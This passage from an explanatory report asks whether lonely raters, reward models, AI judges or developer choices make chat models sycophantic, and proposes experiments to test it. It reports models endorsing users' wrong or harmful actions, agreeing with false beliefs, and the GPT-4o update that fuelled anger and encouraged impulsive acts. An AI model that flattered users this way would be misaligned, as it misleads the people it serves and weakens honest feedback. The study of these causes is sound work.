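Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, and let r be the answer's reward. Let β be the optimisation pressure, which is the inverse of the drift penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 means a β of 10. After ideal training,

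change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the answers that the starting model would give, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over those answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have high values of exp(βr). Training then makes agreement more common, and otherwise it makes agreement less common or leaves it unchanged.

When optimization pressure (β) is weak, the share of agreeing answers changes by about β × Cov(g, r), where g marks whether an answer agrees and r is its reward. The direction of the change then depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the pressure is strong, exp(βr) gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. A few very high-scoring corrections could then make agreeing answers less common, even if the average correction scores lower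 than the average agreeing answer.

The starting model also matters, because training has nothing to amplify if the model never agrees with a false belief. But a rare behaviour can quickly become common. For example, the factor of 166 from the worked example would raise an answer's share from 1% to 63%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference back to raters' choices. They consider only mixed pairs, meaning pairs of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, because comparisons between two agreeing answers cannot show which group raters prefer. Their bias statistic for a message is

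B = average over mixed pairs of log[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, B equals the difference in average reward between answers that agree and answers that correct. A positive B therefore means that weak optimisation will increase agreement.

B can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers are mildly supportive and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are grossly flattering and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed comparisons. The logarithm is 0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the flattering ones, so

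B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

Under weak optimisation, the rare strong dislike of flattery outweighs the frequent mild preference for agreement, so the model would agree less often. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the model would instead agree more often, because training would almost eliminate the flattering answers and multiply the odds of a mildly supportive one by about 58. A developer who knows only how often raters choose validation therefore cannot predict whether training will make the model agree more or less often.

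The Bradley-Terry formula will rarely fit exactly, and Shapira and colleagues give a margin for error. If all the win probabilities for mixed pairs lie between d and 1 − d, and the reward model's predictions of them are wrong by e on average, then

difference in average reward ≥ B − e / (d(1 − d))

If probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. A strong preference among raters in general could exceed this threshold, but the result does not guarantee that a reward model would learn a shift of 0.057, the lonely raters' extra contribution in the worked example.

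### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and added a user's wrong guess. In another version, the user questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt, a chat model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

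Each of the three reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good.

A second experiment tested whether the reward differences predicted behaviour. A chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. The researchers had measured the reward differences on answers from a different chat model, so the match is less likely to reflect the quirks of one model.

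The figure of 30% to 40% may not apply to the largest commercial systems, because the three reward models were small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Style may also explain part of the figure, since the instructions to support the user could have produced more encouraging or confident answers, and the reward models might have favoured that tone rather than the agreement. The experiment used questions with correct answers, whereas a quarrel between friends may not have one. It also included no information about the raters behind the three reward models, so it can't show how much, if at all, their loneliness contributed to the preference for agreement.

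Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it seems more supportive of the user or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers. If so, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be more biased than labels from paid raters who read strangers' messages. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from amplifying it.

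### What one reward learns from a mixed pool

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's loneliness is hidden context, so the reward model has to fit one score per response to the choices of both lonely and non-lonely raters.

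Under ideal conditions, a reward model trained on raters' comparisons provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other available answers. This differs from ranking answers by how much they benefit people on average, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly.

One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. But this information could determine whether a low-income student can afford to go. A large majority of raters vote against including it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though including it would do more good on average.

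Suppose that a comforting answer gives the fifth of users who are lonely a benefit of 10 points each and leaves everyone else 1 point worse off. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but if people always choose what suits them, the comforting answer loses 80% of comparisons. Adding extra lonely raters to the pool would then bring the reward closer to the average benefit. Whether over-representing lonely raters is harmful therefore depends partly on how much users gain or lose from comforting answers, which preference labels do not record.

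The rule also limits the influence of raters with extreme tastes. If the lonely raters in the worked example had a warmth weight of 5 instead of 1, the pool's average weight would rise from 0.58 to 1.78. The warm answer's reward advantage would rise only from 0.57 to 0.93, because lonely raters already chose it most of the time and could not choose it much more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that underweighting strong preferences harms the low-income students but can also be good, because a reward that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

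They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who collected more labels of the same kind still could not tell whether the people who chose comfort needed it badly or only slightly preferred it.

A single reward model can blend the standards of different raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real labels from an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained only on the helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score in 52.4% of cases. The figure was 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The two groups of raters had different instructions, so their choices probably differed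 far more than those of lonely and ordinary raters would.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both. The drop indicated that the combined labels followed more than one standard, even though the training data didn't record which standard each rater had used. A developer could use this method to find messages on which raters seem to apply different standards, but would still have to ask the raters about loneliness to learn whether it explained the difference.

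## Other reasons trained models sound warm and validating

A chat model could become warm and validating even if its raters were representative of the public. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that take their side in a personal conflict, and developers deliberately make models friendly. Language models that judge answers in place of people also seem to favour flattery more than people do. These causes reduce how much of the warmth can be attributed to lonely raters, although nobody has measured how much each contributes in any model.

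### People like being told they were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 chat models with advice from people. Its headline finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which understates the gap if read as a ratio. On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%.

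The models also endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 conflicts where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. When given descriptions of harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed it in 47% of the answers that took a side.

On general advice, 57% to 86% of the models' answers took no side, depending on the model, as did 68% of the human ones, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper. When the researchers included these neutral answers in the count, two of the smallest models explicitly endorsed users less often than people did. The human advice came mainly from popular Reddit comments, and strangers on Reddit may be blunter than friends or paid raters. For the forum conflicts, however, the researchers got similar results when they used crowd workers' judgments as the comparison.

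Cheng and colleagues tested how people react to validation in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one such conflict, a man told his parents about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had miscarried. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what he had done. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that either justified or condemned their behaviour.

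Participants rated the validating answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The live conversations showed a clear but far from universal preference for the validating chatbot. Its quality ratings were 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the published standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one with the validating chatbot would therefore have given the higher rating about 59% of the time.

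The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer validation to a balanced answer, because they didn't include a neutral chatbot. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though it remained polite. They note that participants often took neutral answers as approval. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered a neutral chatbot, most people still chose the agreeable one. However, Yu and Rau's participants trusted neutral or mildly affirmative answers most.

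One of the experiments also varied tone, making some replies sound like a message from a close friend and others like a machine. Tone had no statistically clear effect on quality ratings, but the estimate is imprecise. For critical replies, the preprint gives a range of −0.07 to +0.59 points for the effect of the friendly tone. The estimated effect of validation was 0.64 points, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of tone almost that large.

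### What the statistical controls leave open

Cheng and colleagues report that the effects persisted after they controlled for participants' demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. This does not mean that everyone values validation equally. Suppose that

rating = a + b × V + c × L + d × V × L

where V is 1 for a validating answer and 0 for a critical one, and L is 1 for a lonely participant and 0 for anyone else. Here b is how much validation raises the ratings of people who are not lonely, and d is the extra amount for lonely people. Controlling for loneliness usually means adding only the term with c, which allows lonely people to rate every answer higher or lower. Without the last term, the estimate of b becomes an average over all participants.

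For example, suppose that 20% of participants are lonely, and that validation raises their ratings by 0.90 points and everyone else's by 0.35. The average increase is 0.46, the same as in the live experiment. It would also be 0.46 if validation raised everyone's ratings by that amount. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, controlling for loneliness would leave the estimate at about 0.46 in both cases, and only an estimate of d could distinguish the two cases.

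Cheng and colleagues tested such interactions for the traits they measured. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no trait that changed the effect of validation on ratings of quality, trust or willingness to return. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, a validating reply increased people's conviction that they were right more if they had positive attitudes to AI, but according to the preprint this did not recur in the live conversations.

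The list of traits did not include loneliness. The closest were extraversion, on which lonely people tend to score lower, and neuroticism, on which they tend to score higher. Neither produced an interaction in the preprint's two experiments, even before the correction. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of loneliness, because the questionnaire had just ten items for five traits. Sample size is also a problem, since even with a perfect measure of loneliness, a study of 800 people would detect the difference in the example only about 60% of the time.

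In the example, if lonely people made up 30% of the raters instead of a representative 20%, the average benefit of validation would rise from 0.46 to 0.515 points. About nine tenths of the pool's preference for validation would therefore also exist in a representative pool, even though lonely raters would value validation more than twice as much as other raters.

### Warmth makes a good first impression

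Developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, and warm models do best at the start. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warmer models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people growing to like the colder models.

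The friendlier models led by an average of 7.4 points over the month. A developer who relied on first conversations would overestimate this lead by about half, even if the participants were perfectly representative.

The effect of warmth on ratings depends on what people judge. The friendlier models scored only 0.2 points higher for helpfulness, with a plausible range from about 2 points lower to 2 points higher. Raters who followed an instruction to choose the more helpful answer might therefore give little extra credit for warmth, while raters who chose the answer they enjoyed more would reward it.

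Single sessions also don't show later effects. On 100-point scales, participants with friendlier models scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on sadness when each week's conversations ended. After a month, they were also more interested in seeking AI companionship. A separate trial, in which 1,506 people talked to a model only once, found no clear effect on this interest a month later. The two trials together included 3,534 British adults.

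In the month-long trial, 23% of participants grew more attached to the model, as measured by their sadness about parting from it, even as they came to find it less likeable and engaging. The researchers estimate that one more person followed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier model instead of a colder one. A company that judged satisfaction by return visits could count such users as satisfied, although the trial measured feelings and intentions rather than ordinary product use.

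People in general also seem to like friendliness only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues placed 100 existing models on the same scale, where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the friendliest version in the trial. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, and people's ratings peaked at 0.5. The general public's preferences could therefore explain models becoming somewhat friendlier than they were in 2025, but would not easily explain a model well above 0.5. Lonely raters could explain such a model if their ratings peaked at a higher level.

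### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model may give a feature more weight than the people whose choices it was trained on did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature and changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

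On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36). Across all the pairs, the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's about 39% of the time.

These averages are weak evidence about validation, because the largest disagreements concerned vague answers and jargon. In the sycophancy pairs, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models scored it higher about as often or slightly less often. People and reward models still disagreed on 40.6% of these pairs, not much below the 50% expected from random choices. The reward models were therefore poor at predicting which flattering answers people would like, but they did not favour flattery overall.

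The results for jargon show how reward models could exaggerate a rater bias. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The trained models favoured jargon much more strongly than people did in the controlled pairs. Perhaps answers with jargon were often better in other ways, and the models learned to reward the jargon itself. A slight lean towards validation among lonely raters could grow in the same way, though the sycophancy results show no sign that it did here.

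The human judges in this experiment were more like paid raters than Cheng and colleagues' participants were. They had passed Prolific's test for AI work, judged replies to someone else's question, and had to explain each choice in writing. Their indifference to flattery fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own messages. But the questions also differed, and people who reject flattery in an answer about whether modern art is lazy may still welcome support after a quarrel with a friend.

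Language models that compare answers directly seem more biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on such choices would score the flattering answer 1.1 to 1.7 higher. The extra lonely raters in the earlier worked example added only 0.057. That example used invented numbers, but the gap is so large that a developer who relies on AI judges should check them for flattery before looking for lonely raters.

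All three judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The test covered replies to opinions, not replies to personal problems.

### Developers choose warmth and product metrics reward it

Models have become friendlier across the industry. Kirk and colleagues used an automated judge to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for behaviour that seeks a relationship with the user, such as showing emotion or claiming personal experiences. The average rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Raters' loneliness alone could explain this trend only if many companies had recruited increasingly atypical raters. A simpler explanation is that companies believe customers like friendly products, although companies that hire through the same contractors could also share a rater bias.

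Some of the warmth is intentional. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and acknowledges that these qualities can have unintended side effects. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was meant to improve that personality, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

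OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The model might have encouraged the man in the quarrel example to send a second angry message.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to the thumbs ratings it had added as a reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Tests before the release also failed to stop it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after good results in A/B tests, which compare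 how users respond to two versions of a product.

When OpenAI gave more weight to thumbs ratings in April 2025, it also changed whose judgments counted in training ChatGPT. If the users who clicked were lonelier than the people behind the primary signal, the update made the pool of raters lonelier, even though ChatGPT's users as a whole had not suddenly become lonelier. The users who clicked were also judging answers to their own messages, which could increase sycophancy without any difference in loneliness. Separating these explanations would require data on who clicked and what they were rating.

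After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to steer the model away from sycophancy. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, however, many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer. Kirk and colleagues note that major companies have also begun to let users choose between friendly and more businesslike personalities. This gives users some control, but those who pick the friendly setting may also get more agreement than they wanted.

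A developer can produce this side effect without any human raters. Kirk and colleagues created their friendlier models from example conversations that other language models had written and graded, and the friendliest settings were also the most sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a similar effect in five models fine-tuned on warmer versions of existing answers. Their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models, and they were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness.

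So a developer who wanted only a kinder tone could end up with a model that validates too much, and then wrongly blame the raters. The fine-tuned models gave more validation when users were distressed, which is the pattern Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict from strained raters, although no such raters had trained these models to be warm.

### What each cause predicts

Each cause should leave a different trace if a developer can change one part of the process and hold the others constant.

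| Cause | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| A general liking for validation | Raters who are not lonely also choose validating answers, and a representative pool produces almost the same model. |
| Good first impressions | The same people favour warm answers less after several weeks of use. |
| Errors in the reward model | The reward model favours validating answers even in pairs where most of its own raters chose the other answer. |
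| AI judges | The model becomes more validating when a language model replaces human raters on the same pairs, and the change depends on which judge the developer uses. |
| The developer's design | The model is already warm before preference training, or becomes warmer when the developer changes only its example answers or instructions. |
| Product metrics | The model becomes more validating when the developer gives more weight to return visits or thumbs ratings, even if the people who rate are no lonelier than before. |
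| Lonely or isolated raters | Lonelier raters choose validating answers more often than others do on the same pairs, and changing the share of lonely raters changes the model. |

A model's warmth alone is consistent with every explanation in the table. Even a change in warmth can be ambiguous. With GPT-4o, for example, the personality, the reward signals and the people giving feedback may all have changed at the same time.

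The causes can also combine. An AI judge trained on labels that lonely raters gave years earlier might have learned to favour validation. If a developer then replaced its human raters with that judge, the bias would remain after the people who caused it had left, and a survey of the current raters would not find it.

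## How to test whether rater loneliness matters

Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring people's loneliness, asking them to choose between answers whose warmth varies in a controlled way, and training models on their choices. No known study has done all of this. Developers already check reward models against raters' choices, but the usual check cannot reveal this bias.

### Why the usual check misses the bias

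Developers usually hold back some preference labels, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it ranks the held-back pairs as the raters did. If all the labels come from one pool, the held-back labels contain the same bias as the training labels. Suppose that, for some kind of message, the rater pool chooses the comforting answer 52% of the time and the target population would choose it 48% of the time. A reward model that always scores the comforting answer higher will match 52% of the held-back labels, while one that always scores the blunter answer higher will match 48%. The developer would therefore keep the first model, even though most of the target population would prefer the blunter answer.

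Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same objection about raters under strain. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a related problem in companies that use the same annotators to produce training data and to evaluate models.

Accuracy on held-back labels is also fairly insensitive to bad training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training labels for two small reward models. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but in the smaller model, swapping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. A developer could therefore see almost no change in accuracy while the scores changed a lot. The experiment does not show what a shared taste for warmth would do, because random swaps do not push scores in any one direction.

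A developer could instead use held-back labels from a separate group that represents the target population. That would reveal a mismatch, but only an experiment could show whether loneliness caused it.

### Recruiting and measuring the raters

Researchers should recruit participants from the places where developers find raters. A few days before rating, participants would complete the 20-item UCLA scale for loneliness and answer questions about depression, age, income, education and AI use. Researchers could measure social isolation with the two Lubben items on how many relatives and how many friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month. Answering twenty questions about loneliness right before rating could put people in the mood for comfort, so at that point participants would answer only a few questions about their current mood and whether they want company.

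Language models cannot yet stand in for these people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset to compare four chat models, and had GPT-4o simulate each participant in a parallel experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order overall. But they matched individual people's judgments much less well than people matched their own, and a test of rater loneliness has to measure individual differences.

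### Building the answers

Each pair needs answers in which warmth and validation vary independently. For the man who quarrelled with his friend, four short answers would do this.

| | Endorses the angry message | Criticises the angry message |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry, this must really hurt. You were right to send it." | "I'm so sorry, this must really hurt. Calling her selfish was unfair." |
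| Plain | "She has cancelled three times without replying since. You were right to send it." | "She has cancelled three times without replying since. Calling her selfish was unfair." |

Researchers must also vary whether endorsing the message is correct, which they can do by changing the story. Endorsing it is reasonable in a version where the man has learned that his friend invented her excuses to make fun of him, but poor advice in one where he mentions that she was looking after a sick parent.

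Without both versions, an apparent preference for validation could be a preference for good judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) used a similar design with four chatbots that either adapted to the user's position or stayed balanced, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Testing these combinations matters because the effect of validation may depend on warmth. In one experiment in their preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that validation raised people's willingness to use the model again by about 0.76 points when the reply sounded like a machine, but by only about 0.22 when it sounded like a friend. The estimates are imprecise, but a study with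 only friendly answers could have missed most of the effect.

Neutral answers take work to produce. Ibrahim and colleagues had to pass their neutral chatbot's replies through a language model a second time to remove leftover validation, so a separate group of people should check the finished answers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire for this that scores uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. People tended to trust chatbots more if they rated them as excited and less if they rated them as obsequious, so one overall score could hide opposite reactions.

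The answers in a pair should also be equally long, because a warm answer with an extra sentence could win because of its length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings and found that length was more strongly associated with scores than any of the other eleven text features they measured.

The study should randomize the order of the answers and the topics each rater sees. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more in conversations about controversial subjects, and warmth may also matter more in some subjects than in others. If lonely raters happened to see more messages about grief, an effect of topic could be mistaken for an effect of loneliness. Some pairs of answers should be about spreadsheets or travel, where loneliness probably matters least.

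Two levels of warmth may also be too few, because people in general seem to like moderate friendliness best, and lonely raters might prefer a higher level that is still below the maximum. Kirk and colleagues tested several levels in their British trial, but their method also increased sycophancy, so researchers using it would have to correct for that.

### The choice model

The analysis estimates how loneliness changes the weight that raters give to each property:

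log-odds of choosing A over B = (b + d × L) × W + (v + e × L) × V + (q + f × L) × C

L is the rater's loneliness, in standard deviations above or below the average. W is 1 if only answer A is warm, −1 if only B is, and 0 if they are equally warm. V and C are coded the same way for validation and correctness. The key term is d, the change in warmth weight for each standard deviation of loneliness. If b, the warmth weight at average loneliness, is 0.4 and d is 0.2, a rater of average loneliness chooses the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation lonelier chooses it 65% of the time.

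A positive e would mean that lonelier raters favour validation whether or not the facts support it, which is closer to a taste for sycophancy. The term f helps to detect inconsistency. If lonelier raters give less weight to warmth, validation and correctness alike, they are probably choosing less consistently rather than applying different standards.

The model should also give each rater a personal warmth weight. Otherwise, 40 judgments from one person would count as judgments from 40 people, and the results would look more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues used this approach to separate lasting differences between people from differences between one person's conversations. They found stable individual differences for several features, but with a median of six conversations per person, they could not estimate individual weights well.

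Asking raters whether they like warm answers would be easier but unreliable. In the PRISM data, people who said a quality mattered to them did not consistently give higher scores to answers with more of the text features meant to capture it. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

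### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose that less lonely raters choose the warmer answer half the time and lonelier raters choose it 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 independent judgments

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options.

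Judgments from the same rater are not independent. If each rater judges 40 pairs and the correlation between two judgments by the same rater (the intraclass correlation) is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Each group then needs about 4,600 judgments from roughly 116 raters, for a total of 232 raters. All 40 pairs must differ only in warmth, so any pairs that test validation or correctness must be added to the 40.

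The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. It means that individual raters' choice rates typically differ from their group's average by about 11 percentage points. If the correlation were 0.10, each group would need about 190 raters. Longer sessions reduce the number of raters needed, but only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 79 raters even if each person made an unlimited number of judgments.

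If one person in six is lonely, finding 116 lonely people would mean screening about 700. Splitting ordinary recruits into a lonelier half and a less lonely half avoids the screening, and the choice model can still use each person's full loneliness score.

A 5-point difference is a sensible target because a smaller one would hardly affect a rater pool. If lonely people made up 30% of the pool instead of 20%, a 5-point difference would raise the warm answer's share by half a point. This would raise the odds of the warm answer by about 22% after ideal training, assuming evenly matched answers and a drift penalty of 0.1.

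### From choices to trained models

Researchers would next train one reward model on labels from the lonelier half of raters and another on labels from the less lonely half, using the same pairs and the same number of labels. They would then use both models to score new pairs of answers that differ only in warmth. If the lonelier half chose the warm answer 55% of the time and the other half chose it 50% of the time, the warm answer's score advantage should be about 0.2 larger in the lonelier half's model.

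Two reward models trained on different people will differ somewhat by chance. To measure how much, researchers should also divide the raters at random, perhaps 20 times, and train a pair of models on each division. The difference between the lonelier and less lonely halves is distinguishable from chance only if it is larger than nearly all of these random differences. Noisier labels also shrink every gap in a model's scores, which could be mistaken for a weaker preference for warmth. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each model's warmth gap by its gap between correct and incorrect answers.

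The last step is to train two copies of one chat model, each with a different reward model, and compare their answers to new messages. This step is necessary because Ali and colleagues found that when groups rated answers as more emotionally aware, the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. They used equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared and repeated the training on seven base models, which made the result less likely to be due to one model's quirks.

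The test needs to compare the two trained copies with each other, not with the starting model. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A copy trained on preferences from the lonelier half of raters could therefore become warmer than the starting model even if loneliness had no effect.

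Different labels can also move a model by different amounts, even with the same number of training steps. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes this about models trained on different panels of PRISM raters. Researchers should therefore report how far each copy has drifted from the starting model, and compare copies that have drifted equally far.

People from the target population could judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. An automated measure could supplement their judgments. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used one that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". It measures tone, so validation needs a separate test.

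### Other explanations for a difference

Researchers can randomize which answers raters see but not whether raters have been lonely for years, so lonely raters may differ from others in ways besides loneliness that also affect their choices.

Young adults were lonelier in several surveys and may have different expectations of a chatbot. Raters with low incomes may work faster to earn more. AI use could raise or lower loneliness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which AI companions relieve temporary loneliness and research in which heavy, dependent use makes it worse. Frequent AI users may also have grown used to validating answers, or tired of them.

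To adjust for other rater characteristics, such as age and income, the model needs terms like warmth × age and warmth × income alongside warmth × loneliness. Age or income alone would cancel out, because a rater's age and income are the same for both answers in a pair.

Deciding whether to adjust for depression is harder. If depression makes people lonely and also makes them prefer comfort, researchers should adjust for it. But if loneliness makes people depressed and depression then changes their choices, adjusting would remove part of the effect they want to measure. They should report results with and without the adjustment. A developer who wants to know whether a lonelier pool would produce a warmer model needs the unadjusted difference. Someone asking whether loneliness itself is responsible also needs the adjusted one.

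Careless answers can create a false difference between lonelier and less lonely raters. A person who answers the UCLA scale at random will score about 50, above the American average of 44, and will choose the warm answer about half the time. Suppose all careful raters choose it 60% of the time, and careless raters make up 20% of the lonelier half but only 5% of the less lonely half. The lonelier half would then choose the warm answer 58% of the time and the less lonely half 59.5%. Lonely people would seem to like warmth slightly less, although loneliness had no effect. Attention checks and a few repeated pairs would help identify careless raters.

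Repeated measurement removes some of the remaining explanations. Researchers could measure loneliness and collect new choices several times over a few months, then fit

warmth weight = m + B × (rater's average loneliness) + S × (current loneliness − rater's average)

Suppose a rater's loneliness score is usually 45 but rises to 53 after she moves to a new city. S measures whether raters choose warmer answers than they usually do when they are lonelier than usual. Her upbringing and education have not changed, so they cannot explain a change in her choices, although a new job or a bout of depression could. B compares people who are usually lonely with people who are not, so it describes loneliness as a trait, but any other lasting difference between those people could also affect it.

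Guingrich and Graziano gave participants a 20-item UCLA loneliness scale four times in 21 days, so frequent measurement is practical. Over longer periods, people drop out. The 530 people in PRISM-X were about a third of those who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. If lonely people drop out at a different rate from others, the later results will come from a group with a different share of lonely people.

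PRISM-X also makes an easier first test possible. It included conversations about emotional wellbeing in which participants chose between four models' answers, so researchers could ask the same people to complete a loneliness scale and compare their scores with those choices. Because loneliness would be measured after the choices, and warmth did not vary independently of the answers' other qualities, the results could only suggest whether the full experiment is worthwhile.

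### Auditing finished models

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test that needs only a model's answers. It uses 200 messages, 50 in each of four categories: trauma and grief, loneliness and attachment, neutral requests for information, and borderline messages that might call for either support or a refusal. Each model answers every message at least five times under a fixed system prompt, and then again without one.

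Software would count phrases that validate the user without any "if" or "but" nearby, as well as hedges and clinical language. It would also record how early validation appears, how closely the answer's emotional words match the user's, and how often the model refuses borderline requests. Another measure compares sentences that validate with sentences that redirect the user towards a solution:

(validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

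An answer to the quarrel with four validating sentences and one suggestion scores 2.5, while one with a single validating sentence and three suggestions scores 0.5. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's predictions hold, affected models will score high only on messages about distress. They would compare the models' replies with human replies from peer-support forums, but they acknowledge that these forums are often very validating too, which could make a model's excess validation look small.

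Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available chat model, saved after successive stages of training. The first was trained on example answers, the second on preference comparisons as well, and the third on both plus tasks with checkable results. The pilot would first test whether the automated measures are reliable and rise and fall together as predicted. It would then test whether the difference between answers to distressed and neutral messages varies across the three versions. As of December 2026, they had published the plan but no known results.

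The researchers acknowledge that their pilot cannot show that raters caused any difference. Each stage of training added new data and a new objective, and either could change a model's tone. GPT-4o also wrote some of the example answers and judged the newly generated comparisons, so a more validating second version might reflect GPT-4o's tendencies. Even an audit of models trained by different human raters would have this problem unless the rest of the training was the same. An audit can find models worth investigating, but it needs data about the raters to explain the models' behavior.

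### What each result would mean

| Result | Meaning for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
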